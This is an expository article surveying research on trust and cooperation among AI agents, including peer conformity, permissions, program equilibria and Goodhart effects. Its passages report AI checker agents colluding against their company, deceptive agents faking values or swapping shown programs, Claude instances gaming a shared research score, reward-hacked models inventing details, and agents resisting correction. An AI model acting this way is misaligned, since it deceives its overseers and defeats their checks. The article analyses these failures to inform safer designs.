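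| Source of the wrong answer | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peers with no stated group | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

When the models reasoned first, the average differences between groups could have been due to chance. Without reasoning, even a colour label had an effect, and a "blue" model adopted the wrong answer of a "green" majority only 4.2% of the time. The models had no better reason to doubt green peers than blue ones, so this resistance wasn't good judgement.

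The same study tested a label very similar to a line about values on an agent's card. Models followed wrong peers 19.6% of the time when those peers were labeled "safety-aligned", with nothing to back it up, and 6.2% of the time when they were labeled as not safety-aligned. An unverified claim about values influenced the models more than a shared group did.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested what happens when trusting others means giving up points. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups played ten rounds in which each divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Chen compared one-off decisions with and without this history. When agents couldn't keep any points, the group label alone had a large effect, adding 6.2 points to the gap between insider and outsider for GPT-4.1 mini. When the agent could keep points, the label added only 1.8, while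 the ten rounds of history added another 3.8.

Chen also wrote some histories by hand to see what the agents took from them. With all 15 OpenAI models in the study, an agent that had seen its own group favour the other group did the same. In another version, one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still preferred the insider. Of the three Claude models, Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism towards its own group, even after a history in which everyone else had favoured their own groups.

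### Why the results differ

The studies gave the agents different tasks. Two agents choosing a home together have to agree on what matters, so a partner with the same values is easier to work with. An agent writing a plan gains little from a partner who shares its working habits. Personality isn't the same as values, since a conscientious agent can work diligently for either side, so neither result carries over directly to the other case.

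Group labels had the most effect when agents had little other information or nothing to lose. The effect shrank when Soffer and colleagues let the models reason and when Chen let the agents keep points. That is encouraging for strong models doing important work. But as Soffer and colleagues point out, companies have a financial reason to use small models without reasoning, and those models still respond to labels.

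None of the studies included a misaligned agent trying to win trust. The agents in the conversations about homes had no reason to hide their values, and the personality profiles belonged to candidates that never did any work. A deceptive agent could easily echo its partner's values, call itself conscientious and add a "safety-aligned" label. A record of generous behaviour is harder to fake because the agent has to give something up to earn it.

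A record also depends on the identity check to connect it to the right agent. When Chen hid the group labels and gave the same candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, because the agents could no longer connect any candidate to the past. An agent that can change its name can escape a bad record in the same way.

### Permissions that grow with confidence

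An agent can build a record of how a partner behaves by first giving it jobs where little can go wrong. Arbel and colleagues describe how this might work in a company that people own but AIs run. One AI manager would hold a digital key to the company's assets. It could give other agents narrower permissions, limited by time, type of action or size of payment. If the manager gave full control to an agent with different aims, the company would have no legal remedy, because anything done with a valid permission would count as the company's own act.

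In one example, one instance of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book a flight to Copenhagen. It is hard to say in advance whether they can cooperate. Both might be fairly content as long as someone books a flight, or each might fight for its own city. The Istanbul instance holds the key, and the Copenhagen instance asks for a share in running the company.

The Istanbul instance can start with small permissions, without settling what the Copenhagen instance really wants. It can first let the other instance look up the price of a car to the airport, which is useful for either flight, and then let it book the car. These permissions can expire, and the Istanbul instance can grant wider ones as its confidence grows. The Copenhagen instance has a reason to accept, since it can't achieve anything without the company's resources. It might even give up on Copenhagen and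 help with the aims the two have in common. Arbel and colleagues think that even an agent with quite different goals could do limited work in return for a small share of the resources to use as it likes.

How much confidence a permission needs depends on what is at stake. If p is the chance that the partner is aligned, granting the permission is worthwhile when

p > loss / (gain + loss)

where the gain comes from an aligned partner and the loss from a misaligned one. Suppose letting the partner book the car gains 10 points or loses 50. The threshold is 50/60, or 83%. If free use of the payment card gains 20 points or loses 1,000, the threshold is 98%. At 90% confidence, the manager should let the partner book the car but keep the card.

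Suppose also that a misaligned partner would misuse a car booking half the time and an aligned one never would. After three bookings without trouble, confidence is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5³) = 98.6%, and the manager can hand over the card. But a patient misaligned partner would book every car properly until it got the card. Three clean bookings would then not distinguish it from an aligned partner, so confidence should still be 90%, and the manager would be handing over the card too early.

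Audits and spending limits help against a patient partner because they don't depend on guessing its values. If the partner earns 20 points a week and expects the arrangement to last another year, it would earn 1,040 points by behaving, more than the 1,000 it could take from the card. With three weeks left it would earn only 60, so the manager should lower the card's limit as the end approaches. The threat of losing future work also fails if the partner can take the 1,000 points and apply again under another name.

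## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's programs

The manager with the payment card had to rely on records and spending limits because it couldn't see what its partner would do next. If two agents can read each other's programs, each may be able to predict how the other will act. They can then cooperate without sharing values or merging their goals, even when each would normally gain by cheating.

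### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents work for rival firms, and each holds data that the other needs. If an agent hands over its data, it loses 1 point and the other agent gains 3. They choose at the same time and never meet again. An agent *cooperates* if it hands over its data and *defects* if it doesn't.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1, 3 |
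| Defect, cooperate | 3, −1 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 |

Defecting is worth 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, which gives them 0 points each instead of the 2 each they would get if both cooperated. This makes their situation a prisoner's dilemma. The agents' collective alignment is 0.11, compared with 0.35 for the two cars on the same measure.

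### Choosing a program instead of an action

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of such games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text as input, then cooperates or defects. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could score more by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. There are now other equilibria as well.

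In the simplest cooperative equilibrium, both players submit a program with a single rule: cooperate if the other program's text is identical to this one, and otherwise defect. Each player then gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that two economists, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, had each described such a program before Tennenholtz did.

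This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, makes the original defect against the altered copy. Two firms that wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly get 0 each. They could agree on a list of acceptable variants, but then people would have to do all the reasoning beforehand.

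A program could instead run its partner's program to see what it does. But if the partner's program does the same, each run starts another run, and neither program reaches a decision.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid both problems with a program they call *FairBot*. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it, because it never cooperates with a program that is going to defect.

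A FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a version that gives up after checking every proof up to a fixed length. Two of these FairBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This is hard to predict, because each program seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% expected the search to fail and the programs to defect.

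Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, explains why two FairBots cooperate. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this from the text of the two programs alone, so by the theorem it can also prove S. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

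This can look like getting something from nothing. The proof of the theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself, and for two FairBots it goes roughly as follows:

1. Write a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard way of building such sentences.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combining this fact with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
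3. Each program would find that proof and cooperate. So if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is what L says, so this argument is itself a proof of L.
4. Since L now has a proof, it follows from L that both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to run the other, so the endless regress doesn't start. The two FairBots can also be written in different programming languages. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Duclaux and colleagues have since produced a machine-checked proof of this kind of cooperation.

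The same reasoning can also lead to mutual defection. Suppose two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect. If S is "both programs defect", Löb's theorem applies just as before, and the two programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt FairBot's rule of cooperating once they know the other side will.

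Duclaux and colleagues proved that FairBot and this more trusting program must take opposite actions when they meet, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other. FairBot can't be exploited, so it defects and gets 3, while the trusting program cooperates and gets −1.

FairBot searches through all possible proofs in alphabetical order, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that programs could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried a known proof first. Another drawback is that FairBot defects against a partner that would have cooperated but whose code is too complicated to analyse.

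Reading each other's programs does not solve every coordination problem. If the two identical cars could do so, each would receive the same text and still take the same road. Barasz and colleagues leave open how proof-based programs should choose between several good outcomes.

### Language models that write and read programs

Analysing arbitrary code is hard even when no formal proof is required. In 2013, members of LessWrong held a tournament in which programs could read their opponents' code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs did not use their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models may do better, because they can often predict what a program will do without a proof.

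Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% accuracy when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40% to 80% when it wrote out its reasoning.

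These models are now well behind the best available, so current ones would probably score higher. But an opponent that always cooperates doesn't read its partner's program, so the task didn't test the hardest part of reading a partner, which is predicting a program that is also predicting you.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents running Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. Each program received the opponent's code and played ten rounds. The agents then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, for ten generations in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped.

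The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. In both games, every type of agent scored best against the agents told not to deceive, which the others exploited to some extent. The deceptive agents were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

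Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the coin game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first generation and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves. Such programs can sustain cooperation without reading code, because the players meet repeatedly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that language models can write and adapt strategies than that they can reach Tennenholtz's kind of equilibrium in a single meeting.

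### Strategies in plain English

Glass used strategies written in English instead of code. In a *dictator game*, one player decides whether to share a sum of money equally or take it all, and the other has no say. Glass collected nine strategies, each a short document, and had each one play both roles against every strategy, including itself. For each of the 81 decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the dictator's strategy.

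The sum was 60, and Glass scored money on a scale where each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Taking everything was worth 4.11 and half was worth 3.43. Sharing therefore cost the dictator 0.68 and gave the recipient 3.43, so being shared with once made up for sharing about five times. The table shows the top three strategies and the two that ignored the recipient's document:

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Total score |
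| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators unless they are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. This result depends on the choice of strategies, since seven of the nine shared only under certain conditions. Under Glass's scoring, one Selfish player among eight Generous ones would have won by 64.5 to 58.4.

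When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is satisfied if both share or if both take. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but nothing in Mirror's text determines which outcome occurs. Claude chose sharing, and Glass thinks this is probably what whoever wrote such a rule would intend. Other models mostly read the documents the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78.

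An agent may also refuse to cooperate with a partner because it understands the partner's strategy. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperation, but they took from each other because each correctly read the other's strategy as violating its own rule. Cooperation coalition punishes Generous for supporting selfish players, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous.

### Hidden changes and unreadable networks

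In these experiments, the researchers ran the same programs and documents that the players had shown each other. If the agents belonged to rival firms, one could show the copy-matching program but run one that always defects. If its partner trusted the program it was shown, the agent would get 3 and the partner −1. A partner that expects this will defect too, and both will get 0.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the first player likes. If players don't choose programs at random, the possible outcomes are then exactly the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. The result also applies to an agent that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere, if its partner sees only the tests. Two firms could avoid the problem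 by running both programs on a computer that neither firm controls, but both would have to trust whoever runs it.

Even when an agent honestly shows its program to other agents, they may learn little from it if the program is a neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a network's strategy consists of millions of numbers with no clear meaning to another agent, and that different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. They propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which language models can read and respond to. Their method worked in several small coordination games and a simulated foraging task.

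That makes the strategy readable, but not the model that wrote it. If the code calls a language model to handle unexpected cases, a reader again has to predict what a neural network will do. Readable code therefore helps most when it determines the whole decision, as in a one-off exchange of data.

### What openness can give away

Other agents can exploit weaknesses in a program they can read. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators, so a firm that publishes a program that always cooperates risks being exploited.

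Sharing an agent's program can also reveal information that its principal would rather keep private. If an agent buying a car shows its code to the seller, the seller may learn the highest price the buyer will pay.

No design is safe against every program that might read its code, because the other program can reward or punish any feature it finds there. Barasz and colleagues note that for any program, someone could write a second one that cooperates with every program except the first. They consider such programs unlikely to arise naturally, but a company that wanted to shut out a competitor's agents might write one on purpose.

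### Cooperation against the people in charge

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects both do better if neither confesses than if both do, and their cooperation is bad for the police. AI agents can be in the same position when a company has them check each other's work. If each agent earns a reward for reporting the other's mistakes, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, then cooperating with each other means colluding against the company.

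Duclaux and colleagues used this interpretation to study how much agents need to know about each other to collude. They calculated how each pair of eight simple programs, including FairBot, would play. They then simulated populations in which the programs that scored well became more common. When every program could identify its partner exactly, all the populations ended in full cooperation.

Next, each program received only probabilities for which of the eight programs its partner was. At a *transparency* of 0 it had no information about its partner, and at 1 the probabilities identified the partner exactly. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its partner was one it would normally cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80%, no fully cooperative equilibrium existed at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 every simulated population reached one. When the required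 confidence was 50%, the transparency threshold was 0.14.

A small increase in what agents can learn about each other could therefore lead two agents that would have reported each other to both stay silent. This gives designers a reason to limit what a checker knows about the agent it checks. That limit may be hard to impose when both are copies of one model, since each can already predict the other's behavior fairly well.

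These are toy programs, and the exact thresholds depend on which programs take part. The results for two of the pairings also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. If the main analysis is wrong about the answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same effect in advanced language models but haven't tested this.

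Keeping the agents' programs secret from each other is one remedy. Another, if the company can read the programs too, is to look for a rule such as "stay silent if the other agent will stay silent" and remove it. The danger is greatest when the agents understand each other better than their principals understand them.

### Predicting conduct without knowing goals

A proof found by FairBot shows that a particular program will cooperate with it in a particular game, but not why anyone submitted that program. FairBot's code doesn't mention scores or values. An agent that wants its partner to do well might submit FairBot, but so might an agent that would ruin its partner if it could, because 2 points are better than none.

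Reading an agent's program can give a much firmer prediction than a behavioural test, but only for the situations that the program covers. That may be enough for two rival firms that exchange data once. If one firm then gives the other's agent a payment card, a proof of how the agent handles the data exchange does not guarantee how it will use the card.

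## Why objectives that agree come apart under strong optimisation

When two agents compare goals, the result holds only for the cases they compared. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents are both trying to speed up a program that processes customer records. They rank 20 versions of it in the same order, fastest first. Ana's agent then searches through thousands more and picks one that is far faster because it never saves a backup. Ben's agent gives backups a lot of weight, but the comparison couldn't reveal this because all 20 versions saved them.

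The argument behind the example has three premises:

1. Agents compare their goals on familiar options, including the ones in any tests they set each other.
2. An agent that searches harder considers more options, and the highest-scoring ones tend to be unlike the familiar ones.
3. Agreement about familiar options doesn't guarantee agreement about unfamiliar ones.

An agent that searches hard enough may choose an option its partner dislikes, even if the two agreed on every option they compared. Researchers call the strength and breadth of the search *optimisation pressure*.

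The second premise fails if the list of options is short and fixed, such as three flights to Istanbul. The third doesn't apply to agents with the same utility function, which agree about every outcome, including unfamiliar ones. For other agents, the premises don't determine how large the disagreement will be or whether the partner would have been better off without the search.

### A correlation of 0.9

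Suppose each agent's valuations of the options follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the correlation between the two agents' valuations is 0.9. The numbers below are in standard deviations above the average option. If agent A values an option at x, its partner B values it at 0.9x on average. A picks its own favourite:

| Options A searches | A expects | B expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 |
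| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 |

The gap between them roughly doubles, from about 0.25 to nearly 0.5. But B still gains far more from the longer search than it loses through the gap, so B is better off if A keeps searching.

The agents agree less about the best options than about the rest. The correlation is 0.54 among A's top 1% of options and 0.36 among its top one in a million. Two agents could therefore disagree about how to rank a shortlist even though either would be happy with anything on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call a pattern like this benign because the outcome keeps improving while the correlation weakens.

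The agents can also narrow the gap with little loss to A. If they pick whichever of the million options has the highest sum of their two valuations, the expected value for each is 4.74, which is 0.12 less for A and 0.36 more for B than if A chose alone.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later, simpler wording is now the usual statement of *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Such a measure is a *proxy*, a stand-in for someone's actual goal, as citations are for good science.

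El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when the law holds. They write

measure = goal + discrepancy

and ask what happens to the goal when someone keeps only the options with the highest measure. In *weak Goodhart*, further selection eventually becomes useless for the goal. In *strong Goodhart*, it becomes harmful.

Which of these happens depends on how common very large discrepancies are. They are extremely rare in a normal distribution and far more common, though still unusual, in a *heavy-tailed* one.

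The table shows two of their cases. In both, the goal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its correlation with the measure is about 0.9. In the first, the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.14. In the second, it follows a heavy-tailed power law with a minimum of 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds x is (0.1/x)^2.5.

| Options kept | Average goal, exponential | Average goal, power law |
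| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Top tenth | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top thousandth | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top 100,000th | 0.86 | 0.52 |

An option with a measure of 10 shows why the columns differ. Its goal can't be above 1, so its discrepancy must be at least 9, or at least 10 if its goal is 0. Under the power law, a discrepancy above 10 is 77% as likely as one above 9, so we can infer almost nothing about the goal from a measure of 10. Under the exponential distribution, it is less than a thousandth as likely, so most options that score this high have a goal near 1. That ratio stays the same for higher measures, which is why the average stays at 0.86.

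El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that when a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are a rough guide for heavy-tailed discrepancies. In the power-law example, narrower selection improves the goal until only about the top tenth is left, and with two normal distributions it always improves the goal. So a designer can't tell from a correlation of 0.9 how hard an agent can safely search.

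In the power-law case, too much selection only brings the goal back to its average. The result can be much worse if large discrepancies occur mainly where the goal is low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the expected goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another in which it falls to its minimum, and they use the word "strong" only for cases like that.

These theorems are about one goal and a measure of it. Applying them to two agents means treating B's valuation as the goal and A's as the measure. The algebra still works, but neither paper makes this extension. The results in the table also assume that the discrepancy between the goal and the measure is unrelated to the goal. That would often be false of two agents, for example if A can raise its own score by taking something from B.

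El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users come to like whatever they are shown. The goal and the measure used the same formula for user satisfaction, but the measure underestimated how quickly users get hooked. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the goal and the measure had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The best score on the goal was 56,539. Two agents that both want satisfied users could disagree this much about an algorithm just because they hold different beliefs about how quickly people get hooked.

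### Features that one agent leaves out

Disagreement can also grow without any random discrepancy if each agent values something the other ignores. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents decide how an engineer should spend her time on their program. Both value the first five days spent on reliability at 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points respectively. Ana's agent also values each day spent on speed at 4 points, and Ben's values each day spent on documentation at 4.

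Both agents want to spend the first three days on reliability, since each of those days is worth more than 4. They would make the same plan if they had only three days, but with ten days they disagree about the other seven. If Ana's agent decides, it scores 21 + 28 = 49 and Ben's scores 21.

The opposite happened when users shared a token budget. Extra tokens removed the conflict because each user had only two jobs and so needed a limited number of tokens, whereas each agent here can always use another day.

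Ben's agent hasn't lost anything it already had, but it would if Ana's agent could also cancel the time someone now spends keeping the documentation up to date. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of loss in the case of a person and a machine. The person cares about several attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them all.

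In their example, the designer of a recommender system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The system keeps going because its own objective is still rising. If no attribute can go below 0, it ends with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the others at 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

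Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens to every fixed objective that leaves out an attribute, under two main conditions. First, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, which is usually true if each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the machine will eventually push utility below any given level. The second condition limits how widely the result applies. For example, if the worst that can happen to the documentation is that nobody updates it, Ben's loss is limited too.

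They also analyse two remedies. One is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that gains on its own objective are real gains, but they admit that protecting a large, unknown set of attributes is hard. Ana's agent could do this by leaving the existing documentation work alone, but it would have to know that Ben cares about it. The other remedy is to update the objective regularly to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and doesn't interfere with them. Ana's and Ben's agents could agree to plan three days at a time and then compare goals again.

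### Failures that need several optimisers

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes failures that can happen when several agents optimise at once, even if each agent would be harmless alone.

In the first case, the agents jointly cross a threshold that none of them would reach separately. Suppose ten agents at one company collect data from a supplier's website, which blocks the company if it gets more than 100 requests a minute. At ten requests a minute each, they get as much data as the limit allows. If each speeds up to 11, the company is blocked and they get nothing. All ten want the company to have the data, but an agent that sees only its own requests can't tell how close the group is to the limit.

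The agents can also lead each other into situations that no designer anticipated. Manheim mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

A third failure can occur when agents with the same goal compete for resources. Suppose two agents have 10 credits each, and a server divides its capacity between them in proportion to their bids. If both bid 1, each gets half the server and has 9 credits left to run jobs. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 credits left. Agents that knew they shared a goal could agree to bid low. In Manheim's models, agents don't coordinate and know nothing about one another beforehand. These conditions are more realistic on an open platform than within one company's team.

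An opponent can also deliberately create the large discrepancies that would otherwise arise only by chance. If a hotel's agent knows that a traveller's agent ranks hotels by their reviews, it can post false reviews. The more hotels the traveller's agent searches, the more likely it is to find one with false reviews.

Adding agents to a team also increases optimisation pressure on whatever score the team uses. In the example with normal distributions, 10,000 agents that each look at 100 different options search a million in total. The more candidates a system ranks, the more likely the winner's score is to overstate its quality, an effect that Akhbari (2026) calls the "overfitting tax" in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*. The effect depends on the total number of candidates the system evaluates, so spreading the search over many rounds doesn't necessarily help.

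Akhbari describes a system in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a model from a weaker model's labels. Some ran a method many times with different random seeds and shared only the best result. Others worked out hidden answers by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which scored higher. The agents shared a common score, but it stopped tracking good research as they found ways to raise it directly.

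### How proxies and goals diverge in trained models

Many developers train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of people. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested the effects of optimising such a score too hard. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that beyond some point, more optimisation can lower the score from a better "gold" reward model. This happened both when they trained a language model on the first reward model's score and when they only used that score to pick the best of many answers.

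The rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimising a proxy does no harm if it overrates every answer by the same amount. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent gain is real. They trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxy reward models built from the same two families, and used the average of two much larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in the gold score. In one run, this share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score levelled off and barely fell, which is closer to weak Goodhart than to strong. They attribute this to a penalty that kept the models close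 to where they started.

The two proxies are the nearest thing in this research to a pair of agents that seem to agree. They had learned from the same data, and each picked the better of two answers 79.8% of the time, so they must have agreed with each other on at least 60% of the pairs. But they rewarded different habits. The Qwen proxy favoured confident details, while the Llama proxy favoured signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look up an answer. The table shows the effect of each on the trained models:

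| | Qwen model: left factual questions unanswered | Qwen model: invented details | Llama model: left factual questions unanswered | Llama model: invented details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 10% | 83% | 21% | 95% |
| Trained on the Qwen proxy | 10% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| Trained on the Llama proxy | 67% | 17% | 98% | 30% |

The "invented details" columns come from questions about studies, towns and other things that don't exist. The models already made up most of their answers to these questions, so the Qwen proxy mainly reinforced this behaviour. The Llama proxy reduced it but produced models that avoided most factual questions. A developer who compared the proxies only by accuracy would have thought them interchangeable.

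This experiment is limited evidence about agents. The proxies only evaluated answers and did no planning, the models had fewer than two billion parameters, and the gold score was itself a proxy, though a better one. An independent judge model agreed with the gold score on about 86% of comparisons.

In other cases, performance on the real goal does get worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 of its answers went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

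### Arguments for limiting optimisation

If a little optimisation helps and a lot can hurt, one response is to stop in between. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue mathematically for this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment well and is given a fixed objective about outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold, which is no higher than what the designer could expect from an agent that knows nothing. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, but a very capable one with the wrong objective could make large changes to the world.

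Their first theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the objective must contain about the designer's wishes if the agent is to be safe:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any single outcome if it tried. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the score the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. If that score is about 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, D is 2.3 bits. With this D and a p of one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

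That amount of information is manageable. Marklund and colleagues, however, expect the real amount to be far larger, because describing even one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first couldn't be reached.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, since an agent that learns not to delete one customer's records can usually infer that it shouldn't delete another's. A second version allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits would still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

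They call their result about limited agents "Goldilocks' Law". The agent's choices are pulled towards a mix of the policies that looked best before anyone knew anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. A number λ sets how strongly the agent pursues its objective against that pull. However little information the designer can convey, some objective containing no more than that amount of information, combined with some value of λ, makes the agent do better than those starting policies. The power-law column in the earlier table similarly has its best result in the middle.

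The law assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others. Despite what its name suggests, it proves only that a suitable objective and a suitable λ exist. It does not show that a designer's existing objective will work, or how to find the right λ.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody could find the right stopping point in advance. Their argument runs as follows:

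- Training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the model's size are all limited.
- Nobody can write down everything people want, so the objective is itself only a proxy.
- According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang, whether the resulting discrepancy becomes harmful depends on how common its extreme values are.
- Nobody can measure those extremes without a formula for the true goal.

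They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's size. They also assume that capable agents will tend to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. If so, a mistake could be irreversible, which is why they consider the danger so serious.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. But Maier and colleagues call strong Goodhart only a plausible default, and if we don't know where the danger begins, it is also hard to say where the limit should be. That uncertainty doesn't rule out checking along the way. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, gold checks on some answers during training improved the results. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, even when the expected penalty was the same. Slightly more answers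 than expected scored just below the threshold that triggered one kind of check, a first sign that the models were learning to avoid it.

Updating the objective during optimisation, which Marklund and colleagues also suggest, isn't a complete solution either. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly retrained a proxy that predicted an expert model's numerical scores. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but the model being trained over-optimised it within another 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

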